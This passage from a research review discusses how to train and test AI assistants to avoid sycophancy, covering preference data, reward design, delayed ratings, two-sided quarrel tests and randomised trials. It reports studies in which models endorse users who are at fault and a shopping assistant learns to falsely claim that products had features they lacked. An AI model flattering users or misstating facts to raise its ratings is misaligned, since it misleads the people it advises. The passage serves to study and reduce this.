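Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn the softening too. Their tests used questions with right answers, and they report only early evidence of the same problem in personal advice. The results don't rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. Parents in the SPACE programme learned to comfort an anxious child while declining to reassure them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of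 warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work.

### Correcting the preference data

If the bias comes from the comparisons, a developer can change which comparisons the model learns from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for claims that deserve agreement and claims that do not, then adjusting the mixture. They warn that when the data contains many users who are right, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, but the model may still learn to agree in general. In a simple case from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models trained to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems went on to confirm wrong ones as well.

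Training only on users who are wrong can teach a model to reject correct suggestions too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took questions that models had answered incorrectly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions. A sensible precaution is to build the data in matched pairs, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did. For each trivia question, the user proposes the wrong answer in one prompt and the right answer in the other. The preferred reply corrects the wrong answer and agrees with the right one.

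Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured leaving some factual errors uncorrected. After training on instructions that stressed these values, a small Llama model endorsed unwarranted claims 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that stressed their opposites. The team chose these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer should check an AI judge's instructions for phrases that treat agreeing with users as supporting them.

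*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed result from a clinical setting. The paper is about models that talk to autistic children in a structured Chinese-language treatment. When a child gives a wrong answer or changes the subject, under the treatment's rules, the therapist should stay neutral, repeat or simplify the question, and perhaps give a hint. Praising the answer or following the child's new topic counts as sycophancy because it could reinforce the mistake.

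To build each training pair, the researchers took one model reply and had a second model change as few words as possible to make it better or worse. An expert then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912. The team compared standard DPO, a common preference-training method that needs no separate reward model, with a version that concentrates on the words that differ between the two replies. The table shows results averaged over three base models and three judges, one of them a human expert.

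| Training | Replies without sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on therapy conversations | 62% |
| Also ordinary preference training | 84% |
| Also training that concentrates on the changed words | 91% |

In the model that the researchers examined most closely, ordinary preference training made replies almost twice as long and repetition about four times as common. Concentrating the training on the changed words avoided both problems. This method also gave the best results on a separate test of accepting users' correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones, but its accuracy was only 73%.

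Lai and colleagues simulated the children's wrong answers, and no real child used the trained models. They measured whether replies followed the treatment's rules, not whether children learned more. Their method of building pairs of replies could still be useful for personal advice. If two replies to a user describing a quarrel share a length and a sympathetic opening, and differ only in whether they call the user's plan a good one, a preference between them is evidence about endorsement rather than warmth or length.

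Anthropic built training data for conversations about relationship guidance and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in such conversations, with improvements in other areas too. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the training data may not account for all of the improvement.

### Scoring support and endorsement separately

If a single score covers both warmth and endorsement, a reward for warmth can raise endorsement without anyone noticing. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied models trained for empathy by reinforcement learning. In its main experiments, the trained models endorsed people who were at fault in a dispute more often than the original models, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Endorsement also rose for users who had asked for honesty. A widely used measure of validation did not rise, because it counts most warm replies as validating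 even when they also tell the person they were at fault. A test of emotional intelligence did not reveal the change either.

The evidence on other developers' models was weaker. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* predicted that two publicly released empathy-trained models would both endorse people at fault more often. One did, by 3 to 6 points depending on the judge, but the other showed no clear change.

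Training may be able to change a model's support and endorsement separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that adjusting a model's internal activity could increase or reduce its praise without changing how often it agreed with false claims. But someone must first decide where support ends and endorsement begins. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that better detectors can't settle this, since the same sentence may be kind in one conversation and misleading in another.

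Separate scores also let a developer see what the reward has learned. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward from scores for named behaviours, each with its own weight. An AI judge chose between replies using Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the reward model trained on those choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The study also trained a version that could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made the scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The replies were about poems, mathematical solutions and arguments, but the check would be easy to repeat for personal advice.

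What the developer chooses to penalise matters a great deal. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for mirroring the user's emotions too closely:

Penalty = 0.1 × (emotional similarity − 0.3), or zero if the similarity is below 0.3

The penalty usefully stops at the threshold, so the model earns no extra reward for becoming hostile. But emotional similarity seems the wrong thing to measure. The formula would penalize a sad reply to someone whose father has just died, but not a calm reply that approved of a reckless plan. It would make more sense if it scored unwarranted endorsement instead. The study suggests the two numbers as a starting point and has not tested them.

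### Satisfaction as a minimum

Satisfaction can stay in the reward without becoming something to maximise. A developer could set a minimum and deduct points only when a reply falls below it:

Reward = helpfulness − max(0, minimum − satisfaction)

The table applies this to three invented replies, with a minimum of 5.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Average of the two | Reward with a minimum |
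|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Frank and kind | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Frank and harsh | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 5 |

Averaging the two scores favours the flattering reply. Using the lower score instead favours the frank and kind reply, and the harsh reply gains nothing from its slightly better advice.

This rule fits the therapy finding that low satisfaction is often more informative than high satisfaction, but the studies did not test a minimum or show where to set one. Applying the rule to every reply would also penalize an assistant for delivering bad news that anyone would dislike. Applying it to the whole conversation, or to the average for similar messages, would be better because the assistant would have a chance to recover from an unwelcome but necessary remark.

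### Ratings given after the consequences

When users rate an assistant's helpfulness immediately, their ratings depend on how they expect things to turn out, so the assistant can raise its score by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive in *RLHS* by showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for their ratings.

Two shopping assistants were trained on ratings from another language model, which played a customer who might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution. One assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement. The first assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

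The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Utility in the table is −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Regret is the share of decisions that people regretted.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight away (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
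| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test of satisfaction would have missed a very large difference in how well people did. Similar training also improved utility for simulated users looking for restaurants or university courses.

This is the clearest evidence here that changing when people give ratings can improve the resulting advice. But the simulation could check whether a television had 8K resolution, while a simulator has no such fact to check when it predicts how a woman's sister will answer an angry message. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the assistant no incentive to mislead anyone, because the simulator isn't shown what the assistant said. That removes one incentive, but a simulator that wrongly predicted that most estranged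 sisters soon make up would still train the assistant to advise too little caution about sending such messages.

The therapists missed 39 of 40 deteriorating clients, and a simulator's predictions could also be wrong. A developer should compare its predictions with real follow-up answers for each kind of problem, and use simulated outcomes only where the two agree reasonably well.

### Three grades of long-term signal

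Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to bring long-term results into training, each requiring more resources than the last. In their example, someone repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. Saying that the other person is probably just busy may be a good answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

The easiest signal to collect is a score for whether each reply shows behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. A judge might check whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's view and keeps support separate from endorsement. But a plausible marker can be wrong. Researchers on motivational interviewing expected warnings to put clients off, and found that they did not.

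The middle option is a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The developer can then reward each reply for the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance of a good outcome goes from 40% to 55% after one reply and to 50% after the next, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.05. The rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so an assistant that offends someone and then makes amends, taking the prediction from 50% to 30% and back, gets a total reward of zero.

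The systems that warn therapists about struggling clients make similar predictions and raise many false alarms. A predictor given only a few messages from each user would probably be even less accurate.

The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their real results, such as regret or progress towards a goal. This is the most direct measure, but the results come slowly and depend on much besides the advice. It makes sense to use all three options together, with a small number of real outcomes to check the predictor and the markers. Anderson and colleagues also want to keep helpfulness, support and truthfulness as separate targets, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement. They argue for this design but have not trained an assistant this way.

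### Which choices therapy research supports

None of the therapy studies tested a reward for an AI system, so every choice involves some conjecture. The table shows how much.

| Choice | Finding from therapy | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Score progress on the user's own goal | Standard questionnaires miss changes that clients value | That a judge can estimate this from a conversation |
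| Score support and endorsement separately | Parents in SPACE acknowledged a child's fear but stopped accommodating it, and the children did as well as with therapy | That users respond to an assistant as children do to parents |
| Penalise accusation and contempt | Trials of harsh confrontation found little benefit and sometimes higher dropout | How large the penalty should be |
| Treat satisfaction as a minimum | High satisfaction at Fort Bragg came without better outcomes, while complaints often revealed real faults | The rule itself and the level of the minimum |
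| Score the whole conversation | Clients with repaired ruptures did better than those with unrepaired ones | That repair caused the benefit, and that an assistant's repairs would have the same effect |
| Use delayed outcomes | Therapists often fail to notice or predict deterioration, and monitoring progress helps slightly | That simulated outcomes can stand in for real ones |
| Reward selective disagreement | No direct test; motivational interviewing is the nearest model | That it leaves users better off |

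The case for penalising accusation is the strongest because it rests on randomised trials, although many of their participants were prisoners or under court orders. The case for rewarding disagreement is the weakest, so a cautious developer would give points only for correct information and help with the user's goal, which sometimes require disagreement, and none for disagreement itself.

### Testing for flattery and needless opposition

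Testing can begin with the reward model, before it is used for training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added users' suggestions to questions that reward models could already judge correctly. All five reward models it tested favoured agreement with the user to some extent, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. The study looked at right and wrong suggestions separately, so it could distinguish a useful hint from pressure to agree.

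A good way to test the trained assistant for flattery is to describe the same quarrel to it from each side. Suppose one flatmate thinks the other's boyfriend, who stays five nights a week, should help with the bills. The developer writes the story once from each flatmate's point of view, with the same facts in both versions. An assistant that tells both flatmates they are right is flattering them. If it tells both they are being unreasonable, it may have learned to oppose whoever is speaking.

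The table gives invented results for 100 quarrels in which the assistant took a side each time.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 40 | 10 |
| Sides against whoever tells the story | 5 | 35 |
| Favours the same person both times | 55 | 55 |

After training, endorsements fall from 68% to 38% of replies, but the assistant is no more consistent than before and has mostly replaced flattery with opposition. A developer who counted only endorsements would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. Measuring consistency is not enough either, because an assistant could be consistent by always favouring the tidier flatmate. Trained judges should therefore decide some of the quarrels independently and be free to say that both people have a point. Therapy research offers no direct support for this test, since therapists also usually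 hear only one side.

The test set also needs plenty of users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages to measure unwarranted agreement, but its claims are invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Their grader can identify needless pushback against a valid claim, though their main measure does not count it. A developer would have to add valid claims and report needless opposition separately. Asking each question three ways also helps: with no opinion from the user, with a correct one and with a wrong one. The version without an opinion shows how the assistant answers when the user's view can't influence it.

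Tests should also check whether the assistant changes its mind for good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates giving in to unsupported pressure from responding to real evidence. It found that reducing responses to pressure often reduced responses to evidence too, even when training targeted both behaviours. The woman who wanted to lend her brother £5,000 would make a good test case, with one version where she only gets annoyed at the warning and another where she mentions a guaranteed bonus.

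Test results may depend on how much the assistant can write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones when a user objected, and found that the balance changed with the allowed reply length. Developers should therefore test an assistant with the same length settings its users will have.

### Testing long conversations

An assistant that does well on single messages may still become more agreeable as it learns about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 US college students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice with and without this history. A short memory profile of the user increased unwarranted agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude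 Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before the question, all 14 models they tested became more agreeable. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. What the assistant knows about the user therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. A developer should run the same tests with the user's own profile, with another person's profile and with none.

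Replaying old conversations is a harder test. Anthropic gives a new model real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude flattered the user, and grades what the new model writes next. This shows whether the model can change course after apparently agreeing for ten messages. According to a passage quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026), the classifier Anthropic used to measure sycophancy checks for willingness to push back and to maintain positions when challenged. Those are reasonable signs of independence, but a stubborn assistant could also show both. The replay test should therefore include conversations in which the user made a good point and the earlier version dismissed it.

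Therapy research supports testing whole conversations, because some problems, such as repeated reassurance for someone with OCD, can't be seen in any single reply. The test set should include users who repeatedly ask for reassurance and users who repeat a question because their symptoms have changed. An assistant fails if it keeps answering the first group indefinitely or refuses to answer the second.

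### A randomised trial before release

Simulated conversations can show whether the assistant flatters people less, but not whether it leaves them better off. To test that before a wide release, the developer should randomly assign consenting users to the old or the new version and follow them up using the procedure in the previous section. The new version should first pass the tests for dangerous advice, to reduce the risk that it harms trial participants, for example by telling them to stop taking their medication.

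The developer should write down in advance what result would justify a release. One reasonable rule would require clear progress on users' own goals, no meaningful increase in distress and no increase in the share of people who say following the advice made things worse. Satisfaction would only need to stay above its minimum. A version that people liked more but that did not help them more would therefore not count as an improvement. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update shows how hard it is to hold back a version users like if nobody has agreed on such a rule beforehand.

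Detecting harm to a minority of users takes a larger trial than detecting a change in the average. Suppose that 5% of people who use the old version end up worse off because of its advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%, the developer would need answers from about 2,200 users of each version, roughly three times as many as for the small average difference in the previous section. If the trial can't be that large, a finding of "no significant increase in harm" would be weak evidence that harm hadn't increased.

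The trial should also include at least one measure that wasn't used in training. In therapy, progress feedback looked less effective on separate measures than on the questionnaire that supplied the feedback. The gap could be wider for an assistant trained to raise a particular score, because it has more opportunity to raise that score without improving anything else. If the new version does better on the training measure but not on the independent one, the developer should suspect a problem with the reward before concluding that the assistant has improved.

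We would learn more about the reward itself from a trial with three groups. One group would use the current assistant, another would use a version trained on the new reward, and the third would use a version trained on the same reward without the penalty for endorsement. If the two new versions produced the same outcomes, the penalty would not have helped users, even if it changed the results of the sycophancy tests. This trial would cost more, but it would begin to show how much harm unwarranted agreement does in ordinary use.

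A model that passes its tests can still fail them after a later update. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same evaluations after each major update and comparing which groups of users receive agreement, disagreement or refusal. For instance, an assistant might challenge women's accounts of a quarrel more often than men's while its overall rate of disagreement stays the same. Repeating a full trial after every update would be impractical, but the developer could keep following a small share of consenting users and run another trial if their results worsened.
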